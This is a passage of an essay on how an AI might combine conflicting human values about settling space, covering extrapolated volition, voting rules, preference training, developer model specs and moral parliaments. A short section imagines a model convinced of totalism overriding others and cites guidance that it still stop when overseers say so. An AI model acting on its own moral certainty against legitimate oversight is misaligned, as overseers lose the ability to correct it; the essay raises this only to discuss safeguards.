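People's values are inconsistent, a deeper problem that better surveys would not fix. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI would conclude that she values speed if it watched her, but might conclude that she values saving energy if it asked her. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future benefits, which found annual rates from minus 6 per cent to infinity. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, and at a negative rate it counts for more than today's. How an AI measures the same people's values could therefore decide whether distant stars matter at all.

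One response is to use idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed the best-known version for AI. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. An AI would model everyone's mind and predict what they would want after four changes:

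- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** This includes thinking better, such as noticing a simpler way to get what they want.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing, the AI leaves that desire out.
- **They had grown up farther together.** The AI predicts how people would influence one another, so it does not idealise each of them in isolation.

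The AI would then act where the predicted wishes cohere. Coherence requires strong agreement among many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Where humanity's wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely.

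Yudkowsky also wants the AI to accept a "no" more readily than a "yes". Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Similarly, a prediction that our descendants would treasure the untouched canyons of Mars might be enough reason to protect the canyons, even if few people care about them now.

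This caution helps objectors less the more futures they want to rule out, because Yudkowsky requires little agreement to exclude a narrow range of futures but more to exclude a wide one. Fifteen people in a hundred with strong, clear wishes might therefore save Mars from being dismantled, since protecting Mars rules out few possible futures, but they could hardly secure a ban on all planetary settlement, which would rule out most of them. They might also stop the AI itself from organising settlement, but that would achieve little if it left expanders free to build their own rockets.

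Objectors could not rely even on this much, because later in the same text Yudkowsky makes his rules about coherence optional. He worries that a procedure requiring compromise would be almost impossible to replace. Without those rules, a large enough majority might rewrite the procedure entirely. He accepts as "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He declines to include a bill of rights because he expects to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the AI off. But a judge who shared the majority's outlook might approve an outcome in which Mars is dismantled.

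### Would reflection end the disagreement?

Some people who reject expansion would probably change their minds on reflection. Those who expect space settlement to cause war, for instance, might accept it if they learned of a reliable way to keep the peace. Reflection might also change the minds of some supporters, such as people who want a refuge on Mars but then learn that shelters on Earth would protect them better.

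Reflection could also strengthen some people's objections to expansion. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who believes that bringing people into existence can harm them but never benefit them. Benatar concludes that humanity should die out, which few people would believe without a lot of philosophy. Baum presents this as a case in which idealised values are worse than common sense. If reflection led many people to Benatar's view, the case against settling space would be stronger, but home preservers would object because they don't want humanity to die out.

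MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would bring most people to the same values. They argue that people now agree on goods such as health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, but that advanced technology would let people pursue their ultimate aims, which differ much more. Similarly, two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres in any direction, but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

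1. Either there is a correct morality that does not depend on what anyone thinks, or there is not.
2. If there is, it would probably strike most people as very strange, and they might not want to act on it or even learn about it.
3. If there is not, people's conclusions depend on their starting values and on how they choose to reflect, and both of these vary.
4. Therefore we should not expect most people to converge on the right values and act on them.

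The second premise is largely a guess, since nobody knows what the correct morality would be. The third is more persuasive, but a shared human nature might bring diverging views back together. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that shared preferences are far too weak to lead everyone to the same answer about, for example, which experiences are best. That seems right, but an AI deciding about Mars does not need so much agreement. Expanders and home preservers might well come to agree on keeping Earth even if they never agree on the best use of a distant galaxy. A strict totalist and a strict cosmic preserver seem less likely to converge, because they disagree about whether lifeless places matter at all.

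Many people may also refuse to let reflection change their deepest commitments. The Forethought essay mentions environmentalism as a belief someone might hold fixed while reflecting on everything else, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would see their idealised selves as alien. Suppose a cosmic preserver wants Mars left as it is, and the AI predicts that she would agree to mine it after a million years of thought. If the AI mined Mars on her behalf because of that prediction, it would be hard to say that it had respected her values.

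Yudkowsky's standard for friendship suggests a limit on how far an AI should extrapolate people's wishes. He thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, so if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He does not apply this standard to AI, which he expects to extrapolate more reliably. But the standard suits refusals, because an AI that wrongly overrides a refusal may destroy something that nobody can restore. The AI could correct a factual mistake behind an objection if the objector would accept the correction once she understood it, but it would not treat the consent of her remote future self as permission. That self's warning could still be a reason to delay, as in the cheesecake example, because delay usually leaves more options open.

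### Who chooses how people reflect?

Designers would have to decide how long the imagined reflection lasts, whether people reflect alone or in groups, and how to handle any contradictions that remain. Yudkowsky prefers groups because other people can make us kinder. Baum points out that groups also suffer from groupthink, and that many of the best moral philosophers worked largely alone. Since both choices are defensible, designers could pick the procedure most likely to give the result they already wanted, as Baum explains. Baum and Slavkovik similarly argue that combining people's values still involves moral judgments, which are made elsewhere and often hidden.

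If each defensible procedure had an independent 25 per cent chance of approving total conversion, a designer who could try three and keep the result they preferred would get approval 58 per cent of the time. With sixteen attempts, that would rise to 99 per cent. Yudkowsky would allow programmers about three attempts and considers sixteen far too many. It would be safer to choose and publish the procedure before anyone sees what it recommends.

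Yudkowsky also suggests choosing the procedure by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a powerful AI and wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and then trying to follow that advice himself. He could not persuade them to adopt his values, but he might persuade them to include everyone and to allow for their own errors. Expanders designing an AI could ask what procedure they would want cosmic preservers to use if the preservers were in charge. They would probably not want the preservers to give every lifeless planet a vote, so they should not give a vote to every person who might someday live on those planets.

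## Voting, adding up and proportional rules

After designers decide whose values count and how to identify those values, they need a rule for combining them. We can use the invented population to show how much the outcome depends on that rule, but we also need to know how strongly each group feels. The table gives each group's satisfaction with three options, from 0 for its worst to 1 for its best.

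| Group | Share | A: settle everything, Earth included | B: keep a reserve around Earth, settle the rest | C: settle nothing beyond Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanders | 55% | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Home preservers | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cosmic preservers | 15% | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The numbers between 0 and 1 describe the gambles people would accept. An expander who rates B at 0.99 is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of A and a 1 per cent chance of C. A rating of 0.99 probably exaggerates how much expanders would mind the reserve, since a strict totalist who gave up one star in ten trillion would rate B within a ten-trillionth of 1.

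### Majority rule and other ways of counting votes

Majority rule chooses A, because 55 of the 100 people prefer it to either alternative. The rule is easy to understand and gives everyone the same vote, but it ignores how much each side has at stake. Moving from A to B would set expanders back by a hundredth of the distance between their best and worst outcomes, while home preservers would go from their worst outcome to their best.

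As before, the Borda rule chooses B instead. If an option earns one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, B gets 130 points and A gets 110. But B wins only because C is on the ballot. If the designers removed C as hopeless, A would beat B by 55 to 45, even though no voter had changed their mind about A or B.

This is an instance of a general problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain it with a theorem by Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, puts one option above another whenever everyone does, and compares two options using only people's rankings of those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only such rule is a dictatorship,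 which copies one person's ranking. Rules that avoid dictatorship usually let other options affect the comparison, and they can then disagree with each other. In the paper's example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules each pick a different winner.

Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the result. Expanders could split A into two plans that differ only in which stars settlers reach first. If everyone slightly preferred the same one of these, it would get 210 Borda points to B's 175 and win. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, splitting an option can instead make it lose. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52 per cent of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent at an Indian one. When someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split their votes and the Indian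 restaurant wins.

Instant runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, so near-copies do not change which restaurant wins. But it chooses A in the invented population, because A already has a majority of first choices. The ballot also has to include doing nothing. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* treats whether to build a system at all as the first decision the people affected should have a say in. The equivalent for space is C, so leaving C off the ballot would decide part of the dispute in advance.

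### Adding up satisfaction

The AI could add up satisfaction instead of counting votes, multiplying each group's satisfaction by its share of the population and choosing the option with the highest total.

- **A:** 0.55 × 1 = 0.55
- **B:** 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.86
- **C:** 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.42

B wins easily, and would still win if expanders rated the reserve much lower, as long as their rating stayed above about 0.43. Adding up is attractive mainly because it accounts for how little expanders lose from a reserve that gives home preservers everything they want. Bargaining between the groups could also lead to B, though that depends on what would happen if they failed to agree.

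Cosmic preservers do badly under this rule, as they do under majority rule. Their disappointment counts towards the sum, but a small group needs very strong feelings to outweigh a large one, and each person's feelings can count for at most 1.

### How astronomical stakes swamp everyone else

A totalist could object that this limit is arbitrary, because much more is at stake in settling the supercluster than in one person's attachment to Earth. Suppose we remove the limit and measure everything in units of one good life. Losing Earth might be as bad for a home preserver as losing their own life. B would then be better than A by 1 unit for each of the 30 home preservers and by 0.1 units for each of the 15 cosmic preservers, a total of 31.5 units in favour of the reserve.

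On Bostrom's higher estimate, the Sun could support 10²⁵ minds if people used all its energy. If the 55 expanders are strict totalists, each reports a loss of about 10²⁵ units from leaving the Solar System alone. Together they report 5.5 × 10²⁶ units against 31.5, so A wins.

Shrinking the reserve would not help. Even if it took up the room of only one possible person, the 55 totalists would each report a loss of 1 unit, and their total of 55 would exceed the preservers' 31.5. Totalists don't need a majority either, because one of them could outweigh all 45 preservers over any reserve with room for at least 32 more people.

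The swamping happens partly because the totalists report external preferences and all 55 of them count the same possible lives. Ignoring external preferences would prevent it, but correcting only the double counting would not, because 10²⁵ lives counted once still outweigh 31.5.

The totalist could reply that this is the right answer, and that if 10²⁵ lives are at stake, people's attachment to one planet should give way. The totalist may be right if totalism is true. But an AI only needs to combine people's values if it doesn't know which moral theory is true, and in that case it can't let one theory set the units for all the others. If the sum has no limit, the decision goes to whoever attaches the largest numbers to their beliefs. A cosmic preserver could claim that destroying one untouched star is worse than losing 10³⁰ lives, and C would then win by an even larger margin.

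### What a common scale assumes

The gap between the best and worst options probably doesn't matter equally to everyone, which weakens the defence that the 0 to 1 scale estimates how much people care. Someone who expects to die before any of this happens may hardly care which option wins, yet on this scale their mild preference counts as much as a home preserver's fear of losing the planet. This could happen often, since the polls suggest that many people are undecided about space.

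A better defence is that the scale gives everyone equal influence, just as elections give everyone one vote without assuming that all voters care equally. People can show which differences matter most to them by where they place the options between 0 and 1. The scale is also fair to the totalist by this standard, although it leaves out the absolute size of the stakes. A totalist whose preferences would outweigh everyone else's in an unlimited sum barely objects to the reserve on the common scale, because nearly everything the totalist wants would still happen.

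Equal influence still depends on the list of options. Suppose the designers add human extinction, which none of the three groups wants. Strict totalists would hardly change their ratings, because a civilisation confined to Earth already achieves almost none of what they hope for. But preservers might consider extinction ten times as far below their best option as A is. Their ratings of A would then rise to 0.9, and B's lead over A would fall from 0.31 to 0.03. If they considered extinction a hundred times as far below, A would win. Designers should therefore set the scale using only options the AI might actually choose, and fix the list before anyone submits ratings.

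Adding up ratings also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the expanders all rated B at 0 instead of 0.99, its total would fall to 0.32 and A would win. The preservers could not prevent this by exaggerating too, because B's total would reach only 0.45 even if they all rated it at 1. A majority that coordinates its ratings can therefore get the same result as under majority rule.

Conitzer and colleagues discuss using the median, or middle rating, instead of the average as a possible remedy for dishonest ratings. If three people's honest ratings of an answer are 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first person can lower the average to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting 0, but no rating they report can change the median from 6. In the invented population, however, the median rating is 1 for A, 0.99 for B and 0 for C, so using the median also gives the majority its first choice. An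 AI that could reliably infer people's values from other evidence would not have to trust their ratings, but people would have to trust its inferences.

### Giving each group its share

Proportional representation gives each group influence in proportion to its size, as elections do with seats in a parliament. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters applies the idea to long series of decisions. He recommends a rule that Phragmén devised in 1890s Sweden, which favours people who have so far approved of few decisions. If 30 per cent of voters agree in every round, the rule guarantees that they will approve of at least 30 per cent of the decisions.

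In one example, an AI must decide one by one whether to settle each of 100 distant star systems or leave it alone. The 85 expanders and home preservers want every system settled, though the home preservers want this less strongly, and the 15 cosmic preservers want every system left alone. Majority rule settles all 100. Under Phragmén's rule, each decision carries a load of 1, which its supporters share equally. The AI chooses the option whose supporters would end up with the smaller load per person, counting their loads from earlier decisions. Settling the first system would give each of its supporters a load of 1/85, while leaving it alone would give each cosmic preserver 1/15, so the AI settles it. After five settlements, a sixth would raise each supporter's total to 6/85, which is more than 1/15, so the AI leaves the sixth system alone. By the end, it has left 15 of the 100 systems alone.

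This works because there are many decisions of roughly equal importance. The guarantee depends on how many decisions a group approves of, not how much each one matters. Home preservers could win thirty decisions about moons that matter little to them, lose the one about Earth, and still have received their proportional share. A designer would have to weight the decisions by importance, which brings back the problem of finding a common scale, or divide the territory so that each group gets the places it values most.

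When a choice is single and indivisible, only a lottery can make influence proportional. The AI could pick one person at random and do what that person most wants, which is called random dictatorship. That gives A a 55 per cent chance, B 30 per cent and C 15 per cent. Expanders could expect an average satisfaction of 0.85 and home preservers 0.44. Both groups would prefer B for certain, which gives them 0.99 and 1. Only cosmic preservers gain from the lottery, and their average rises only from 0.1 to 0.18. It would be strange to accept a 55 per cent chance of losing Earth to treat everyone fairly when 85 people out of 100 would rather not hold the lottery.

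### When chatbot training ignores minorities

The same problems arise on a smaller scale when developers train chatbots on human ratings. If 50.1 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49.9 per cent prefer another, unconstrained standard training would make the model always give the slightly more popular answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of case to show how a tiny difference in opinion can completely determine a model's behaviour. According to a survey that Peters quotes, current techniques also tend to treat disagreement between raters as noise. That would be reasonable if the raters were all trying to answer the same factual question, but not if they want different things.

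Raters may also be unrepresentative. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* borrows the lottery that organisers use to select citizens' assemblies. Developers can train only on the ratings of a panel that meets demographic quotas, or keep everyone's ratings and weight each person by their chance of selection. Both methods address this bias, but a perfectly representative panel of 100 would still contain 55 expanders, who would win every vote between A and B.

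Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining ratings openly, instead of leaving it implicit in the training method. In one version of their proposal, several people rank the same answers, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the model learns from the result. In another, the system predicts how a representative group would vote and follows the predicted outcome. Conitzer and colleagues present this as a research programme and leave the choice of rule open.

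Peters points out that choosing a rule openly does not by itself protect minorities. Suppose 60 per cent of raters dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. If the developers combine rankings separately for each prompt, the majority wins every time and the model never uses emojis. A proportional method would track how each rater responded across prompts and recommend emojis about 40 per cent of the time. Peters reports preliminary evidence, from a large dataset of moral judgments about self-driving cars, that proportional methods took several perspectives into account while Borda-style methods followed the majority.

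### A proportional rule for pairwise ratings

Developers often know only which of two answers people prefer, not which group each rater belongs to. Kim and colleagues show how to estimate the possible sizes of the groups from the comparisons alone. If 15 per cent of people prefer C to its strongest rival, at most 15 per cent can rank C first. The method calculates this upper limit for every option, then picks an option at random, with each option's probability proportional to its limit.

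In the invented population, the ceilings are 55 per cent for A, 45 per cent for B and 15 per cent for C. They add up to 115 per cent, so the method divides each by 1.15 and chooses A with a probability of 48 per cent, B with 39 per cent and C with 13 per cent. B gets more than its proportional share because cosmic preservers also prefer it to A, and the comparisons count them the same as people who rank B first.

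Kim and colleagues prove four guarantees:

- **Monotonicity:** an option never loses probability because people rank it higher.
- **Pareto efficiency:** the method favours an option over another if everyone prefers it.
- **Proportionality:** every group's first choice gets at least a certain fraction of its proportional share. In the invented population that fraction is 87 per cent, and developers can calculate it without knowing the true groups.
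- **Limited manipulation:** a group's size limits what it can gain by misreporting. Cosmic preservers could raise C's chance from 13 to 15 per cent by pretending to prefer A to B, but this would also raise A's chance from 48 to 55 per cent.

They also prove that no method can both guarantee every group some share and always choose an option that beats each rival in a pairwise vote. Their method therefore includes a setting that moves it gradually towards the majority's choice.

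They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With standard training, people preferred the system's choice to a randomly drawn film 78 per cent of the time, but the worst-served group got none of its proportional share. The proportional method gave that group 49 per cent of its share, but lowered the success rate against a random film to 60 per cent. When they trained a small language model on simulated raters' favourite colours, the method raised the worst-served group only from zero to 9 per cent of its share, and the success rate fell from 86 to 62 per cent.

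So proportionality can greatly reduce overall satisfaction, at least when one film or colour is widely popular. The definition also counts only first choices, so it leaves out the best reason for choosing B, which is that 55 people consider it nearly as good as A.

### A jury that changes over time

People's values also change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers had built AI in 1956 and given it the values of their time. If people had then used it as widely as they use chatbots today, it might have held back moral progress for decades.

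In Freedman's proposal, developers first learn a small set of scoring functions that capture the main ways people's preferences differ, and describe each person by how much weight they put on each function. When the AI has to answer a question, it proposes several answers, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. From time to time, the developers survey new people, calculate their weights and add their models to the jury pool, which takes far fewer resources than retraining the whole system.

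To test the idea, Freedman simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, setting their values by hand along six moral dimensions, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Juries of 30 chose between answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven cases out of nine. When juries mixed the centuries, the rules agreed on only one question out of three. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose the sixteenth-century jurors' favourite answer under two of the rules and the twentieth-century jurors' favourite under the other two. Freedman says that the experiment is too small to support general conclusions about when the rule matters, but it fits the example of the invented population, where the choice between A and B depends on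 the rule.

Because jurors submit only rankings, multiplying a juror's stakes by any positive number doesn't change their ballot. This prevents a totalist from outweighing the others with claims about 10²⁵ minds. But the rankings also don't show that expanders barely mind the reserve, and A would win under instant runoff, Freedman's preferred rule.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can lag behind the population. If values move by at most a distance *d* between surveys and the jury includes people from the last *n* surveys, using old jurors adds an error of at most (*n* − 1)*d*/2. With five surveys, that is 2*d*. Estimating each juror's values and using a limited number of jurors add further errors. Including more surveys brings in more jurors but makes the average juror more out of date.

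### From chat answers to planets

These methods suit chatbots partly because chatbots make the same kind of choice repeatedly. A recommender that serves a minority taste on 15 per cent of evenings gives that minority some of what it wants, whereas a single draw to decide whether to dismantle Earth leaves the losers with nothing. Updating the jury can improve later answers, but it cannot restore a planet that an earlier jury voted to dismantle.

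Chatbots can also avoid choosing between views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a model could list several typical answers to a controversial question, or that different groups could build their own AIs. Listing answers works for a chatbot asked about Mars, but an AI that directs industry has to mine the planet or leave it alone. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that AIs with different goals might come into conflict, which would be far more dangerous if the AIs controlled spacecraft.

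None of these experiments tests what happens when some people believe the stakes are astronomical. Raters who like different films or colours have small and fairly similar stakes. Experiments with simulated raters show whether a method works as intended on known preferences, but not whether real people would accept its decision about Earth. The mathematical results are more useful here, because Arrow's theorem and the conflict between proportionality and majority choice apply to decisions about planets as well as films.

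### What developers' documents say

Leading developers publish documents on how their models should behave, but these mostly cover whose instructions to follow and how to use judgment. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It states that "good values" does not mean a fixed set of correct values, and it generally puts practical wisdom ahead of strict rules. Many of its passages also aim to prevent concentrations of power, which should reassure people who fear that one group will impose its vision of the future on everyone.

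Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, but they favour clear rules when errors would be very harmful, when judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three conditions seem to apply to converting a planet, so their reasoning supports a written rule that protects a reserve.

They write that humanity must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes" in the transition to powerful AI, but people disagree about which choices about space would be such mistakes. Preservers think dismantling Mars would be one, while some expanders would say the same about letting distant galaxies move out of reach. A more definite protection is that Claude should prioritize not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even when it is confident in its own moral reasoning. A model that became convinced of totalism should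 therefore still stop when its legitimate overseers told it to, though this helps objectors only if the overseers are willing to stop it.

Minorities get a weaker kind of protection. The constitution distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as its users, and others whose interests it should take into account. If a mining company asked Claude to plan a mine on Mars, a cosmic preserver outside the conversation would at most belong to the second group. Claude should also respect users' decisions about matters within their own lives, which resembles exemption but doesn't extend to decisions about Mars.

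OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's Model Spec in October 2026, based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. These values could support leaving a village alone. It is less clear how they apply to someone who grieves for a planet they will never visit, because the model would first have to decide whether that person is affected.

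Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A dispute between expanders and preservers would be a difficult case. Under the spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits. This order can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but it gives no obvious answer when one user wants Mars mined and another wants it left alone.

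## Moral parliaments and bargaining

A lottery over first choices gives small groups some influence, but most people in the invented population would rather have the reserve around Earth for certain. The groups might do better if they could make deals before the draw. A moral parliament allows such deals. Its delegates represent rival moral views, hold seats in proportion to each view's support, and bargain before they vote.

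### A parliament for one person's doubts

Bostrom designed the moral parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true, not for populations. He suggested it in 2006, developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord, and published a short sketch, *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, in 2009. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns to it. Suppose someone gives egoism a 90 per cent chance of being right and total utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total wellbeing, 10 per cent. The utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on most issues in exchange for more influence on the few that matter most to them. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction.

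Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, work through a smaller case. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent confidence in a view that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30 per cent in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10 per cent in a view that counts clams too, which favours the curry. Her remaining 20 per cent is in a view that forbids pork and allows either of the other dishes. Kira would eat the pie if she followed the view she finds most likely, and the linguine if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible. A parliament would probably choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it and many strongly object to another dish.

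The main rival to the parliament is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which means scoring each option under every theory, weighting the scores by the theories' probabilities and adding them up. This requires a common scale, and an improbable theory can determine the result if the stakes under it are high enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive. If she counted an insect's suffering like a person's, even a one-in-a-million chance that insects suffer would give them a thousand times the weight of the whole human population. In a parliament, a theory's seats depend only on its probability, so higher stakes do not give it more seats.

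### Why small groups have something to trade

Under ordinary majority voting, a group with 55 of 100 seats has no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting. Delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes or propose new options. Each then casts one vote, and an option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A group with 15 seats controls a 15 per cent chance of getting its way, which gives the other delegates a reason to bargain with it.

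Suppose the invented population has a parliament of 100 delegates. As before, A settles everything, B keeps a reserve around Earth and settles the rest, and C settles nothing beyond Earth. If every delegate votes for their group's favourite, the result is the lottery described earlier. Expected satisfaction is then 0.847 for expanders (0.55 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.99), 0.435 for home preservers and 0.18 for cosmic preservers.

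Expanders barely mind the reserve, so they would lose only 0.0055 by moving all 55 of their votes from A to B. Cosmic preservers, who care a little about Earth, would gain 0.055. In return, cosmic delegates could move some of their votes from C to B. For each vote moved, cosmic preservers would lose 0.009 and expanders would gain 0.0099. The table shows the available deals.

| Votes cosmic delegates move to B | Final vote | Expanders | Home preservers | Cosmic preservers |
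|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | A 55, B 30, C 15 | 0.847 | 0.435 | 0.18 |
| 0 | B 85, C 15 | 0.842 (refuse) | 0.985 | 0.235 |
| 1 | B 86, C 14 | 0.851 | 0.986 | 0.226 |
| 5 | B 90, C 10 | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.190 |
| 6 | B 91, C 9 | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.181 |
| 7 | B 92, C 8 | 0.911 | 0.992 | 0.172 (refuse) |

Any deal that leaves C with 9 to 14 votes is better for all three groups than no deal. B alone would not be better for all three, because it gives cosmic preservers only 0.1.

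Home preservers gain the most and give up nothing. They could not have negotiated this result themselves, because any gain for them in the choice between A and B is a loss for expanders. Expanders want fewer votes for C, and only the cosmic preservers' delegates are voting for it. Home preservers therefore benefit from having a more extreme group in the parliament, although they could also threaten to vote for C themselves, which would hurt them much less than it would hurt expanders. The deal also depends on cosmic preservers caring at least slightly about Earth. If they rated B at 0, they would offer nothing to save Earth, and the lottery would go ahead.

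### What changes when the delegates represent people

In both the 2009 sketch and Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. For Kira, this keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk that a view she thinks 10 per cent likely wins the draw. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but imaginary delegates know only what we stipulate.

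Among people who disagree, the trick would cheat some of them. Suppose cosmic delegates agree to keep ten votes and move five. B then has 90 votes and is certain to win, so the ten votes they kept have no effect. Cosmic preservers end up with 0.1, when they could have expected 0.18 without the deal. An AI could run the negotiation between simulated delegates who did not know the real rule, but the people they represented could find out. And if everyone knew that the largest vote wins, the expanders would have no reason to give up A. So in a parliament of people, the lottery has to be real, and someone has to be willing to carry it out.

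The seats also differ in meaning, since in Kira's case they represent how likely each theory is to be true, and in a population they represent how many people hold it. An AI that was 90 per cent confident in totalism would give totalists 90 seats in a parliament representing its own uncertainty, but at most 55 in a parliament of the invented population. Objectors therefore have reason to ask which kind of parliament a designer has in mind, because the first kind gives them influence only so far as the AI thinks they may be right.

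Outvoting people can wrong them, especially if the vote is about their own lives, whereas ignoring a theory such as egoism wrongs nobody. If delegates could trade away the village's right to refuse AI in return for a few galaxies, the parliament would protect the villagers less well than Mill's harm principle. It would be safer to keep such matters off the agenda and let delegates bargain over things nobody has a prior claim to.

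### The Nash bargaining solution

The table of possible deals does not show which one the groups should choose. The best-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. In the version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt to moral theories, the solution is the deal that maximises this product:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × (u₃ − d₃)^p₃

Here *u* is a group's satisfaction with the deal, *p* is its share of the population, and *d* is its satisfaction with the default outcome if the parties reach no agreement (the "disagreement point" in bargaining theory). A deal qualifies only if it leaves every group at least as well off as the default.

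Multiplying gains favours even divisions. A deal that gives two parties gains of 4 and 4 scores 16, while one that gives them 2 and 6 scores only 12, although both add up to 8. Nash's reason for multiplying was that, when the parties have equal weight, no other rule meets four conditions:

- **Scale invariance:** measuring anyone's satisfaction in different units makes no difference.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other available deal is better for someone and worse for nobody.
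- **Symmetry:** parties in identical positions get identical results.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing a deal that would not have won leaves the winner unchanged.

Weighting the groups by size gives up symmetry, because a larger group then gets more than a smaller one in the same position. The first condition matters most here, because if totalists multiply all their numbers by 10²⁵, the product for every possible deal goes up by the same factor and the same deal wins. Nash bargaining therefore stops totalists from swamping the other groups, as they can when values are added without a limit, and it doesn't require putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1.

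If the lottery is the default and B is mixed with a chance of C, the product is highest when the chance of C is 10.1 per cent. The product is about 0.060 at 9 per cent, 0.075 at 10 per cent and 0.063 at 12 per cent. Adding any chance of A lowers it. This mix is almost the same as the deal in which cosmic delegates move five votes. If the three groups had equal weight, the chance of C would be nearly 12 per cent.

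Cosmic preservers gain only 0.01 in satisfaction from this bargain, while home preservers gain 0.555. The bargain is fair in the sense that everyone prefers it to the lottery, but it doesn't compensate cosmic preservers for how badly the lottery already served them.

### A tenth of a chance or a tenth of the galaxies

Few people would want to decide the future of the cosmos by a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of confining humanity to Earth. A more attractive plan is to keep the reserve around Earth, leave 10 per cent of the other galaxies untouched and settle the rest. The two plans are equivalent under Nash bargaining if everyone's values are linear, meaning that each further galaxy matters as much as the first. Under either plan, expanders get 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and cosmic preservers get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

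Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this equivalence as a problem for the Nash approach. In their example, James cannot decide whether helping poor people or helping animals does more good, and feels drawn to dividing his donation. The Nash solution can justify dividing it even when his values are linear, but in that case it equally justifies tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum. They doubt that people who like dividing the donation would be equally happy with the coin toss.

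Linearity is a fair assumption for strict totalists, because a second galaxy can support about as many lives as the first. It does not hold for people who want settlements as insurance against extinction, because 90 per cent of the galaxies would give them all the insurance they need, while the draw would leave them a 10 per cent chance of having none.

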